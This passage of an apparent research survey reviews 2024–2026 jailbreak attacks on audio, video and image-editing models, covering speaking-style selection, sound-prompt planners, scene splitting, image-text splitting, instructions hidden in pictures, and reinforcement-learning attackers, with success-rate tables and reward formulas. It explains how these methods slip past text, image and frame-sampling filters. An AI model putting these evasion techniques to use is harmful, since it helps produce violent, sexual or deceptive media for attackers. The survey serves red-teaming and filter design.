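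Cui and colleagues considered training MAMJ's image generator too but decided against it. Most of the failed attempts they examined were refusals by the target, and only a few came from images that didn't match the description. That is a reason to work on the planner first, though an image that matches the description is not necessarily the most effective one. When Mao and colleagues trained STARE's generator as well as its editor, its success rate on LLaVA rose from 22.0% to 31.4%. Nobody has yet reported the same comparison for MAMJ.

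## 2025–2026: attacks through speech and on sound generators

An attacker can vary the apparent age, gender and mood of the voice in a spoken request while keeping the words the same. In late 2025, researchers trained a small network to choose speaking styles for harmful requests. A year later, another group trained a language model to attack text-to-audio generators, which turn written descriptions into sound.

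### What a voice adds

Some voice assistants convert speech to text and pass only the text to a language model. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this conversion discards tone and emotion. End-to-end models process the sound directly, so the way a person speaks can influence the answer. A filter that reads only the transcript cannot block one delivery of a sentence and allow another, because both produce the same text.

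Yu and colleagues found that changing the tone of voice alone made little difference to how often plain harmful requests succeeded. They had a speech synthesiser read 300 requests in a neutral voice and in an urgent one. The urgent voice raised the attack success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime, about two more harmful answers, and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, about four more.

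*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 246 harmful requests on 12 models, varying the voice's gender, accent and speech synthesiser. The average success rate stayed between 21.9% and 24.5%, and recordings of real people reached 21.5%. Individual models varied more. Spirit LM, an open model, went from 27% with the default American accent to about 40% with each of three others, so an attacker who adapts to one model could exploit differences that don't show up in the average.

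Switching from text to speech raised the average success rate of requests from 17.0% to 21.5%, but the effect varied by model. LLaMA-Omni's rate rose from 9.6% to 58.9%, while Qwen2-Audio's stayed at about 7%. Peng and colleagues attribute such differences to how developers connect the audio encoder to the language model and train the two together.

### StyleBreak: choosing a speaking style

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBreak*, trained a network that takes a harmful request and selects one of 70 styles, each combining one of seven emotions, one of five age groups and one of two genders. GPT-4 rewrites the request to suit the emotion, and a speech synthesiser reads the new version in a matching voice. Because the choice of emotion changes both the words and the voice, the results of the full attack do not isolate the effect of delivery.

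In separate tests, Li and colleagues kept the original words and varied only the voice. Emotional voices raised the success rate by an average of 9.1 percentage points on four open models, and the success rate was 13.3 points higher with elderly voices than with children's. These effects are larger than the average differences in the other two studies, but Yu and colleagues tested plain requests only on commercial models, and Peng and colleagues did not compare emotions or ages.

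The reward is the average of four yes-or-no checks on the target's reply:

- it contains no typical refusal phrase;
- a classifier decides that it answers the request directly;
- it violates a safety policy;
- its harm score is above a threshold.

A reply that avoids the usual refusal phrases but contains nothing harmful still earns a quarter of the maximum. The absence of these phrases is weak evidence of success. Ultravox, one of the targets, used none in 96% of its replies to plain spoken requests, but the classifier counted only 4% of the attempts as successful.

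#### A one-step problem

Li and colleagues describe the training as reward-weighted classification. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the correct label for each example. Here the labels are the emotion *e*, the age *a* and the gender *g*, and the reward *r* sets how much each example counts. For a request *q*, the usual form of such a loss is

loss = −*r* · [log π(*e* | *q*) + log π(*a* | *q*) + log π(*g* | *q*)]

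where π is the probability that the network gives to each choice. An attempt with a reward of 1 influences the network four times as strongly as one with a reward of 0.25, and an attempt with no reward has no influence. If the network itself picks the styles during training, this is the REINFORCE rule that JANUS also uses. If the styles come from a fixed collection of earlier attempts, it is ordinary supervised learning with weighted examples.

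Either way, each decision has only one step, in which the network receives a request, picks a style and gets a reward. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem. In RL-JACK, by contrast, each rewritten prompt becomes the next state, so the attacker can learn that an early action can lead to a later reward. StyleBreak can make several attempts at a request, but the network's only input is the request, so its second choice doesn't depend on why the first failed.

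#### Learned and random styles

Li and colleagues trained the network on 200 requests and tested it on 50 others, with three attempts per request. The table shows the attack success rate as they added each part of the attack.

| Target | Plain speech | Reworded | Reworded, random style | Reworded, learned style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
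| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% | 16.9% |

Learning added about 13 points over random styles on the first two models and between 2 and 3 points on the others. The test set had 50 requests, so each request counts for 2 points. On MERaLiON, nearly all of the improvement came from the new wording and the random voices.

A network that reads each request is useful only if different requests need different styles. Li and colleagues support this with six requests for which the most successful style varied, but that is a small sample, and the trained network strongly preferred the same two emotions on all four models. One well-chosen style might therefore do almost as well, but Li and colleagues did not compare the network with the best fixed style under the same conditions.

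The network also tended to choose male voices, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that attacks in male voices succeeded 8.3 percentage points more often than those in female voices. Peng and colleagues found almost no difference, with average success rates of 23.5% and 23.4%. On Qwen2-Audio, which both groups tested, Peng and colleagues' male and female voices each reached 15.4%. The two groups used different synthesisers, requests and judges, so the preference may come from the recordings that StyleBreak's synthesiser imitated.

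Li and colleagues also applied the network trained on Qwen2-Audio to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-4o, adding StyleBreak to other attacks raised their success rates by 2.1 to 9.5 points, depending on the attack. They did not compare these results with random styles, so the gain does not show that the network's learned choices transferred.

### AUTEUR: planning a sound

The targets in *AUTEUR* (2026) generate ten-second clips and, like basic image generators, rely on filters to block harmful requests.

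The attacker's action is an acoustic plan, a description divided into fields. One field gives the main sound, others give the situation and background sounds, and the rest describe the qualities of any voice, such as its emotion. A fixed program combines the fields into a prompt. Because the fields are separate, the attacker can revise the setting or the voice without changing the main sound.

#### Training the planner

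The planner is a language model with 7 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate example plans that an AI model wrote and people reviewed. Reinforcement learning then uses the generated sound as feedback. If the filter blocks the description or the plan is invalid, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is

*R* = w₁ · harm + w₂ · scene + w₃ · voice

Two audio-language models score the harm. The other reward terms measure how closely the clip matches the events and vocal qualities in the original request. Harm has most of the weight, so a harmful clip that doesn't match the request can still get a high reward.

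The training algorithm is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each attempt with the others for the same request:

advantage = reward − average reward of the other attempts

Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. With rewards of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.13, the advantages range from −0.02 to 0.02 under RLOO and from −1.34 to 1.34 under GRPO. Small differences in the judges' scores, which may be noise, therefore have much less influence under RLOO. A group in which the filter blocks every plan still gives the planner no signal.

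A KL penalty of strength β keeps the planner close to the model that imitated the examples. *AUTEUR* includes a proof that the ideal planner under this objective satisfies

probability of a plan ∝ starting probability · exp(expected reward / β)

For example, if β were 0.1 and one plan's expected reward were 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's would increase by a factor of about 7.4. Training can make an uncommon plan common, but a plan that the starting model would almost never write remains unlikely, which is why the examples in the first stage matter. The formula describes the best possible result, which training may not reach.

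The planner's weights stay fixed after training. The planner writes a plan, and the audio-language model Audio Flamingo 3 identifies what is missing from the clip. The planner can then revise the setting and the voice, for up to 20 rounds.

#### Results on four generators

*AUTEUR* compared the attack with PGJ and FLIRT, both of which it adapted from attacks on image generators. FLIRT updates its example prompts after evaluating each generated clip.

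| Target | AUTEUR | FLIRT | PGJ | AUTEUR's average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM (open) | 71.9% | 60.6% | 43.1% | 8.7 |
| TangoFlux (open) | 79.4% | 68.8% | 69.4% | 7.6 |
| Kling (commercial) | 95.6% | Not reported | Not reported | 2.4 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 73.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 5.2 |

Kling's result provides little evidence about evasion because its filter accepted 98.8% of AUTEUR's first descriptions. Without a test of the original requests, it is unclear how many needed a planner.

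The clearest evidence that learning helps comes from the two open generators. AUTEUR's combined success rate on them was 75.6%. Without reinforcement learning, it fell to 63.1%, below FLIRT's 64.7%. Skipping the imitation stage instead gave 65.6%.

Prompts that the planner refined for one generator also worked on others. Those made for AudioLDM succeeded 66.9% of the time on TangoFlux, and those made for TangoFlux succeeded 51.2% of the time on AudioLDM.

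### Judging a sound without words

Spoken answers can be judged from a transcript, but a scream has no words to transcribe. The same scream might come from an assault, a horror film or a fairground ride. A text filter evaluates the event in the description, while an audio judge evaluates only the resulting clip. The two can disagree without either being obviously wrong, which leaves it debatable whether the clip counts as harmful.

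AUTEUR counts an attempt as successful only if two audio-language models judge the clip harmful and one of them also identifies the intended kind of harm. These judges are not fully independent of the attack. One, Audio Flamingo 3, also supplies part of the reward and guides the revisions. The other, Qwen2-Audio, is not used in training or revision, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-Omni, which supplies the rest of the harm score. The planner may therefore have learned which sounds these models rate as harmful.

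Removing descriptions of the voice from the prompts lowered the combined success rate by 40.3 points, compared with 16.3 for descriptions of the scene. The voice descriptions may help the generator produce a more disturbing sound, or they may mainly affect the judges.

*AUTEUR* checked its automated judges against ratings by ten students from the research team's laboratory, with seven listening to each clip from the two open generators. The majority of listeners agreed with the automated verdict on harm for 88.9% of clips, and confirmed 86% of the successes as both harmful and true to the original request. Counting only these would reduce the combined success rate from 75.6% to about 65%. But the listeners saw the original request, which may have led them to hear what it described. Playing the clips to other listeners without the request would show how much this mattered.

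### Speech attacks without reinforcement learning

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, classify attacks by whether they change the words, the speaker's delivery, the audio signal or the model's internal representations. They tested five attacks, none of which trains a policy, on ten open models with 100 harmful requests, and measured how long each attack took.

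| Attack | Attack success rate | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain speech | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Spoken version of a standard text jailbreak | 17.6% | 10.7 |
| Request placed among harmless material | 16.5% | 11.2 |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 11.9 |
| Up to 20 random changes to the signal | 22.3% | 58.5 |
| Up to 20 random speaking styles | 45.8% | 74.8 |

Random speaking styles had the highest success rate but took about six times as long as role-play. In 75 seconds, an attacker could try role-play on six requests and expect about two successes, but less than one from random styles. The random search also varied the language of the request, so tone and accent alone do not explain its success.

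Fixed delivery styles can help when the attacker combines them with another jailbreak. Yu and colleagues designed five styles by hand and used them to read out an existing jailbreak based on nested stories, without changing its words. On GPT-4o Realtime, the average success rate was 48.1% with a neutral voice and between 53.6% and 56.7% with the five styles. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the neutral voice reached 87.3%, and three of the five styles did slightly worse.

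The gain on Qwen2.5-Omni is uncertain because two tables report different success rates for the neutral voice on the same standard set of requests, 56.2% and 80.3%. The best style reached 84.6%, an advantage of either 28 or 4 points. Only 13% of the failed spoken attempts on this model were refusals. In most of the others, the model stopped early or repeated itself. A style might therefore raise the success rate by making the speech easier for the model to process, without weakening its safeguards.

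The strongest attack in Peng and colleagues' comparison was AdvWave, in which a language model rewrites the request after each failed attempt, for up to 30 rounds. It does not train an attacker either. Its success rate averaged 96.2% across the 12 models. In the same comparison, attacks with success rates above 60% typically needed at least 100 seconds per request, while some attacks near 40% took about ten seconds. Yu and colleagues' highest success rate, 98.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from adding delivery styles to AdvWave, which reached 89.6% on that model without them.

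#### Does learning pay for itself?

None of these five papers compares a learned audio attack with an unlearned one using the same total resources. Feng and colleagues measured time but did not test StyleBreak. The *AUTEUR* team did not state how many queries FLIRT and PGJ could use.

StyleBreak's comparison with random styles comes closest, because both had three attempts per request. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the number of random attempts needed to match the learned network is

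3 · ln(1 − learned rate) / ln(1 − random rate)

This gives about six attempts on Qwen2-Audio, seven or eight on Qwen2.5-Omni, and between three and four on MERaLiON and Ultravox. The true numbers are probably higher, because repeated attempts help less on harder requests.

This estimate leaves out the queries used in training. Trying all 70 styles once on each of the 200 training requests would take 14,000 queries. If training required that many, the network would need roughly 5,000 new requests on Qwen2-Audio, or 3,000 on Qwen2.5-Omni, to save as many queries as its training used. An attacker with only a few requests would use fewer queries by making a few extra random attempts than by training the network.

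## 2024–2026: weaknesses found in models that read or make video

A video filter has to handle events that unfold over time, and often a starting picture as well as a written request. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways to get harmful content past these filters. Reinforcement learning can only teach an attacker to exploit weaknesses like these, which the target already has.

### Harm in a series of scenes

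T2VSafetyBench, which Miao, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to measure the safety of text-to-video models. It contains 4,400 harmful prompts, including a group on temporal risks, where each event is harmless on its own but the sequence is harmful. A judge model scores a series of frames from each clip for harm from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counts as a successful attack.

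Some attacks on video models, such as *T2V-OptJail*, search for a single prompt that passes the filters and stays close in meaning to the forbidden request, much as attacks on image generators do. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes SceneSplit, an attack that uses the way a clip develops over time by presenting a forbidden event as a series of scenes. Each scene could belong to many harmless videos, but the generator has to produce one clip that fits them all, and few harmless clips do.

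Lee and colleagues tested this explanation on five prompts of three scenes each. They gave the generator one, two or all three scenes and made three clips from every combination.

| Scenes in the prompt | Clips made | Clips judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 4 |
| Two | 45 | 14 |
| Three | 15 | 11 |

The share of harmful clips rose from 9% to 73%. Five prompts are too few for precise rates, but the increase is large. In this test, the scenes did more harm together than separately. Lee and colleagues did not shuffle them, so the test does not show whether their order matters.

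A text filter also rates the scenes as less harmful. OpenAI's moderation model gave the original violent prompts an average harm score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same requests rewritten as scenes scored 0.22, and the individual scenes averaged 0.04.

#### How much the scenes contribute

The main test used 220 prompts from T2VSafetyBench and allowed SceneSplit up to 15 attempts at each.

| Target | Original prompt | SceneSplit, one attempt | SceneSplit, up to 15 attempts |
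|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | 33.1% | 42.7% | 78.2% |
| Hailuo | 40.9% | 56.4% | 84.1% |
| Luma Ray2 | 39.5% | Not reported | 77.2% |
| Kling 1.0 | 37.2% | Not reported | 78.6% |
| Sora 2 | 30.5% | Not reported | 68.6% |

With one attempt, SceneSplit added about 10 percentage points on Veo 2 and 16 on Hailuo. The rest of the increase came from further attempts, which were much more effective with feedback. On Veo 2, five versions written without feedback reached a 46.4% success rate, while five attempts that each responded to the last result reached 60.9%. SceneSplit also records what has worked and reuses it for similar requests. Without that record, its success rate after 15 attempts was 69.1%. SceneSplit does not train a policy, but these gains suggest that an attacker that learns from its results could do well against video models.

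SceneSplit also raised the success rate on LTX-Video, an open model with no safety filter, from 41.3% to 82.3%. Bypassing a filter can't explain this increase, so the attack must have either made the model more likely to depict the harmful content or succeeded by making more attempts. The same may partly explain the high rates on commercial services.

### Harm between a beginning and an end

In *Between Safe Boundaries*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used temporal consistency, a video generator's property of keeping a clip continuous, to produce harmful events from descriptions of the harmless moments before and after them. For example, if a prompt describes a vase on the edge of a table at the start of a clip and broken pieces on the floor at the end, the generator will probably show the vase falling, even though the prompt never mentions a fall.

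A video diffusion model removes noise from all the frames of a clip together. The middle of the clip therefore depends on both descriptions, and the model fills in an event that neither contains.

Clips are expensive, so Peng and colleagues' attack does most of its searching in text. A language model guesses what would happen between the two moments, and the attack scores that guess:

score = pass · (λ₁ · relevance + λ₂ · harm)

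Pass is 1 only if a text filter accepts both descriptions, relevance measures how close the guessed event is to the forbidden request, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A tree search explores several sequences of rewrites, dividing its effort between those that have scored well and those it has barely explored. The attack sends only the most promising candidates to a video model and, like SceneSplit, trains no policy.

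Peng and colleagues tested 700 prompts from T2VSafetyBench on four commercial models.

| Target | Original prompt | SceneSplit | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| Sora 2 | 32.7% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Seedance | 36.1% | 51.4% | 61.3% |
| Kling 1.0 | 35.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% |

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from a test on Veo 3.1. When Peng and colleagues kept the search but applied it directly to the original prompt, the success rate fell from 69.6% to 45.2%. The full attack needed an average of 2.5 clips per request, compared with 5.3 when it relied on the language model's guesses instead of feedback from real clips. The version without feedback also succeeded less often (60.4%).

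The newer attack did slightly worse than SceneSplit on prompts about harmful sequences of actions, where a weakness in handling time might be expected to show most. It averaged 66% across the four models, against 69.5% for SceneSplit. It did much better on pornography, averaging 72% against 35.5%, and that category alone accounts for about a quarter of its overall lead.

SceneSplit also scored lower in this test than in its own paper, at 52.3% versus 68.6% on Sora 2 and 56.0% versus 78.6% on Kling. Part of the gap comes from three prompt categories that Peng and colleagues included and Lee and colleagues had left out. These include public figures and copyright, where SceneSplit rarely succeeds because its rewording removes the features that identify a person or character. On the 11 categories that both groups tested, SceneSplit averaged 61.1% on Sora 2 and 65.6% on Kling in the newer test,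 which closes roughly half the gap. The two groups also used different judges and prompt samples.

### What a frame-by-frame filter misses

Peng and colleagues describe a typical output filter for video. It samples frames from the finished clip, runs an image classifier on each and blocks the clip if any frame is classified as harmful. Such a filter can fail in two ways.

It can miss a short event between the frames it checks. If harmful content is visible for *d* seconds of a clip lasting *T* seconds, and the filter picks *n* frames at random, the chance that it picks none of the harmful ones is roughly

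(1 − *d*/*T*)^*n*

If an eight-second clip contains half a second of harmful content, one random frame has a 6% chance of showing it, and eight random frames have a 40% chance. A straightforward remedy is to check a frame every half second, which takes more computation but would catch every event of that length, provided the classifier recognised it.

The other failure remains even if the filter checks every frame. A clip of someone putting money into a till, played backwards, shows someone taking money out. Both clips contain the same frames, so a filter that classifies each frame separately and ignores their order can't tell them apart.

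The companies do not disclose their filters, so the tests on commercial models do not show which failure occurred, or even whether these services filter frame by frame. Peng and colleagues' judge received the prompt and one frame per second of video, all together, so the harm in the successful clips was detectable at that sampling rate, at least by a judge that could compare frames. The filter needed a better classifier if a single frame was enough to reveal the harm, or needed to consider frames together if the judge had to see several.

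### A picture and a text that pass separately

Many video models accept a starting image along with a text prompt. A photograph of two political rivals and an instruction for two people to embrace are each harmless, but together they can produce a convincing clip of an event that never happened. Neither input contains anything that a filter checking it alone would block, as when a request to a vision-language model is split between text and image.

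*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 392 image-text pairs in ten categories of harm and used them to test five models. GPT-4o scored the resulting clips for harm from 0 to 100. Average scores ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for the open model CogVideoX. They cannot be compared with the percentages above, which are success rates.

A low harm score can also mean that a model is bad at following instructions. Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest score for quality as well as for harm, and a model that cannot produce the requested action will not produce a harmful one either. The two commercial models tested, Gen-3 Turbo and Kling 1.0, are also old, so the scores are weak evidence about current services.

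Ma and colleagues then checked the texts with Llama Guard and the pictures with LLaVA-Guard, two models that classify content as safe or unsafe. They report that these separate checks failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. The checks did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the text often describes the harmful act. The text check caught 35% of the self-harm prompts but none of the misinformation prompts. SafeGen-Bench therefore includes both pairs whose text is harmful by itself and pairs that are harmful only when the text and picture are combined, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of combining them.

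#### The picture as an anchor

In *The Price of Consistency*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a starting picture has its effect because models that accept one learn to keep the rest of the clip consistent with it. With text alone, repeated attempts at the same request give varied clips, and some drift away from the harmful content. Li and colleagues call the picture a visual anchor because it limits this drift.

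The researchers measured the effect on Wan 2.2, an open model, by making ten clips per request with and without a picture and comparing descriptions of the clips. With a picture, the average distance between clips for the same request fell from 0.57 to 0.27, where 0 means the descriptions have the same meaning. The distance from the forbidden request fell from 0.59 to 0.48.

Li and colleagues also argue that the drift is a safety mechanism, because safety training steers the model towards harmless content. Their measurements do not show this. A short text leaves much of a scene unspecified, so the clips would vary even without safety training.

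Li and colleagues' attack, DIVA, splits a forbidden request between an image and text. Unlike RunawayEvil, a reinforcement-learning attack on image-to-video models, DIVA needs no training. Li and colleagues compared the full image-text pair with several alternatives on Wan 2.2.

| Input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original request as text | 57.6% |
| DIVA's text only | 55.4% |
| DIVA's picture only | 53.4% |
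| DIVA's text with a written description of the picture | 65.4% |
| DIVA's text with its picture | 73.7% |
| DIVA's text with a blank picture | 58.0% |
| DIVA's text with an unrelated picture | 28.6% |

The same text succeeded about half as often with an unrelated picture, which is good evidence of anchoring. The matching picture also did 8 points better than a written description of it. However, the text and the picture each produced a harmful clip more than half the time on their own, so for many of these requests the harm did not depend on combining two harmless inputs.

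Given one attempt per request on commercial services, DIVA succeeded on 77.5% of requests with Grok Imagine, 75.4% with Hailuo 2.3 and 62.1% with Sora 2. SceneSplit reached 65.0%, 61.1% and 58.2% in the same test. DIVA's lead on Sora 2 is 11 of 280 requests, so it could be due to chance.

A filter that checks text and pictures together can still miss what they mean in combination. DIVA's pairs of text and pictures passed Llama Guard 4, which checks both together, 73.0% of the time. The texts passed a text filter 83.1% of the time, and the pictures passed an image filter 77.6% of the time. If an operator used those two filters side by side, between 60.7% and 77.6% of the pairs would pass both, depending on how often the filters caught the same pairs. The joint filter was therefore not clearly better than two separate ones.

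### Instructions inside a picture

Some image-editing models also take instructions from the picture itself, such as arrows, circles and written words that show what to change. A filter that checks only typed text cannot detect a harmful instruction in the picture.

In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) sent 1,054 pictures containing harmful instructions to image-editing models and left the text field empty. Their attack success rate counts every request that passes a model's safeguards, even if the edit fails. Their high-risk ratio counts only valid edits that a judge model rated at least 4 out of 5 for harm.

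| Commercial model | Passed the safeguards | Valid and seriously harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 97.5% | 73.8% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3% | 52.0% |

The second column is more informative because an open model without a filter scores 100% in the first column whatever it produces. The 18-point gap between the columns for GPT Image 1.5 consists of edits that were invalid or less harmful.

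In a smaller comparison, Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 refused most harmful requests given as text but carried out many given inside pictures. This supports the explanation that their safeguards cover typed instructions better. Qwen-Image-Edit and Seedream 4.5 were vulnerable to both, so putting the request in a picture made less difference for them.

Hou and colleagues also had the open version of Qwen-Image-Edit assess each request in words before editing. The high-risk ratio fell from 90.3% to 61.7%, which suggests the model could recognise some of the harmful instructions when asked to look for them. A video model that can read instructions in its starting picture may have the same weakness, but the experiments covered only still pictures.

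### Models that read video

In *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied which properties of a video make a model that reads it more likely to give a harmful answer. For each of 1,460 harmful requests, they made videos of up to four short clips, each showing a different scene related to the request. The request was either typed or printed in the video.

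Across eight open models, the average success rate with typed requests rose from 56.7% with one clip to 64.6% with four. It rose more in two of the more serious categories, from 43.2% to 63.2% for illegal activity and from 22.9% to 40.9% for hate speech. With requests printed in the video, the overall average rose only from 67.2% to 70.3%.

Results differed widely between models. With typed requests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 50.8% to 68.7%, while LLaVA-Video-7B stayed at about 67%. Kang and colleagues conclude that varied content weakens the models' safeguards. They tested this on four models by repeating one clip instead of adding new ones. They also sent frames from the videos as separate images. In every case, the request was printed in the video or image.

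| Model | One clip | Four different clips | One clip repeated four times | Frames as separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.0% | 80.3% | 63.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4% | 73.2% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.0% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 49.9% | 50.7% | 28.4% | 32.8% |

Attacks using four different clips succeeded much more often than attacks repeating one clip, but on three of the four models they succeeded only slightly more often, if at all, than attacks using a single clip. On those three models, the gap arises because repetition lowered the success rate, which Kang and colleagues do not explain. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B became clearly more vulnerable with more clips.

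The difference between video and images is more consistent. All four models gave harmful answers 15 to 30 percentage points less often when they received the frames as separate images. This fits the idea that developers have done more safety training with images than with video.

Kang and colleagues used this difference to build a filter. Before processing a video, the model is shown one randomly chosen frame as an image and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The filter lowered the average attack success rate from 67.3% to 17.4%, though the rate was still 33.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 29.7% on InternVL3.5-8B.

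One frame may have been enough because the harmful request was printed in the video, so the filter could read it without understanding the scenes or their order. The result does not contradict the weaknesses of frame sampling described above. The comparison covered only harmful videos, so it did not measure how many harmless ones the filter would reject.

#### The setting around a request

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Jail*, tested an attack that is harder for such a filter to handle. It leaves the harmful request's wording unchanged and places it in a video whose setting makes the request look like part of an ordinary activity. They found that a model may refuse a request in one setting and answer it in another. They attribute this to the model treating the request as part of the task that the video implies, instead of judging it separately.

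One version of the attack shows the whole request throughout the relevant part of the video, and another spreads it over successive frames. On HADES, a public set of harmful requests, the two versions had average success rates of 91.5% and 89.4% across eight models. On the two commercial models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, success rates on HADES ranged from 82.0% to 86.9%.

The version that spreads out the request still succeeded 72.3% of the time with an image filter in place, as one would expect if no single frame contains enough of the request to look harmful. This figure is not directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' 17.4%, because the two groups tested different models and requests.

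The success rates also measure the whole attack, not just the effect of the setting. For each request, the attack tries different settings and accompanying texts, using the target's answers to choose what to try next, until it succeeds or runs out of queries.

This is a feedback-guided search that does not train a policy. Kang and colleagues used a fixed collection of videos, so their attack involves no learning either. Chen and colleagues' review of earlier attacks on video-reading models describes none that trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. The evidence for video-reading models therefore comes from fixed inputs and searches, although researchers have already trained attackers against models that generate video.

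## Late 2025 onward: reinforcement-learning attacks on video generators

In late 2025, two groups used reinforcement learning to attack video generators. *TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, November 2025) trained a language model to write prompts for text-to-video models. *RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, December 2025) trained a policy to choose attack strategies for image-to-video models. Both papers appeared at CVPR 2026.

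| | TEAR | RunawayEvil |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A harmful request | An image and a caption, which may be harmless |
| State | The prompt written so far | The current image |
| Action | The next token, until the prompt is complete | One strategy from a growing list |
| What stands for harm in the reward | How well the clip matches the harmful request | A judge model's verdict on the clip |
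| Retries after training | A vision-language model revises the prompt | A vision-language model revises the text and the image edit |

The success rates in both papers' summaries include the retries, which do not change the policy, so those rates do not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

### TEAR: writing prompts for video

TEAR, by He and colleagues, is designed for developers who want to test a video model before release. The attacker model, a version of Llama 3, starts from a harmful request, called a seed. For each seed, it writes a prompt that should look harmless to a text filter but still produce a clip that is harmful because of its sequence of events.

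To create training examples for the attacker, He and colleagues use another language model to rewrite a set of seeds. They keep the rewrites that pass several text filters and produce a clip that a judge labels harmful. The attacker first learns to imitate these prompts, then trains with PPO on new clips from the target. Because it already writes some prompts that work when PPO begins, rewards are less sparse than they would be for an untrained model.

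PPO has an advantage when each attempt requires generating a video, because it can learn from one clip per seed. One pass over 400 seeds would take 400 clips with PPO and 3,200 with GRPO using groups of eight. A poor value function would reduce this advantage because PPO would then need more passes.

#### The reward

The reward has a part for the prompt and a part for the clip. For a seed *s*, a prompt *p* and a clip *v*, they are

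prompt reward = α₁ · (1 − toxic(*p*)) + α₂ · (pattern(*p*) + 1) / 2

video reward = min(β, (match(*s*, *v*) − γ₁) / θ₁ + (coherence(*v*) − γ₂) / θ₂)

The terms have the following meanings:

- toxic(*p*) is a hate-speech classifier's confidence that the prompt is hateful;
- pattern(*p*) is the cosine similarity between the prompt's embedding and the average embedding of a set of reference prompts from the imitation stage;
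- match(*s*, *v*) measures how well the clip fits the meaning of the harmful seed;
- coherence(*v*) measures whether the clip is consistent over time, whatever it depicts.

The constants γ and θ rescale the two video scores so that the attacker can add them, and β caps their sum. PPO maximises

prompt reward + video reward − λ · log(π(*p* | *s*) / π₀(*p* | *s*))

where π is the attacker and π₀ is the attacker as it was after the imitation stage. The last term is a KL penalty. If training makes a prompt ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty for that prompt is about 2.3λ. A prompt that has become less likely has a negative logarithm and so earns a small bonus, but the penalty is never negative on average.

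None of these terms measures whether the clip is harmful. The match term stands in for a harm judge, on the reasoning that a clip that fits a harmful request must be harmful too. SneakyPrompt's reward made the same substitution for images and had the same weakness. The models that supply the match and coherence scores learned from people's preferences between generated videos, so they are suited to rating how well an ordinary clip follows its description, and they might lower the score no more for a missing weapon than for a missing hat.

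Because the terms are added, a strong score on one can also make up for a failure on another. The example below uses invented numbers and a cap of 1.5, and it omits the KL penalty.

| Attempt | Prompt reward | Match | Coherence | Video reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent prompt, harmful clip | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.45 |
| Openly harmful prompt, harmful clip | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.85 |
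| Innocent prompt, harmless clip | 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.25 |

The cap keeps the openly harmful prompt from scoring 2.35, almost as much as the successful attack. Even with the cap, that prompt scores higher than the innocent prompt with the harmless clip, although a service with a text filter would block the harmful prompt and return no clip.

The classifier behind the toxicity term is also a poor fit. It detects hate speech, but He and colleagues attack in six other categories: violence, gore, self-harm, pornography, illegal activity and disturbing content. A prompt can plainly describe a stabbing without expressing hatred towards anyone, so the term may do little to steer the attacker away from wording that other filters catch.

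#### Results on two open models

He and colleagues tested TEAR with 390 seeds, 65 in each category, drawn from T2VSafetyBench and other sources, and used GPT-4o to judge the clips. They compared TEAR with FLIRT and ART, two attacks they adapted from image generators, and with two existing sources of unsafe video prompts, T2VSafetyBench and UVD. The last column gives the share of prompts that passed a text filter, as a range across three filters and both models.

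| Attack | Hunyuan-Video | Wan 2.2 | Prompts passing a text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEAR | 82.3% | 80.5% | 94% to 97% |
| FLIRT | 57.2% | 56.4% | 49% to 52% |
| ART | 52.6% | 49.7% | 92% to 93% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 40.8% | 37.2% | 51% to 54% |
| UVD | 29.0% | 31.0% | 89% to 91% |
| Ordinary prompts | 2.6% | 2.3% | 97% to 99% |

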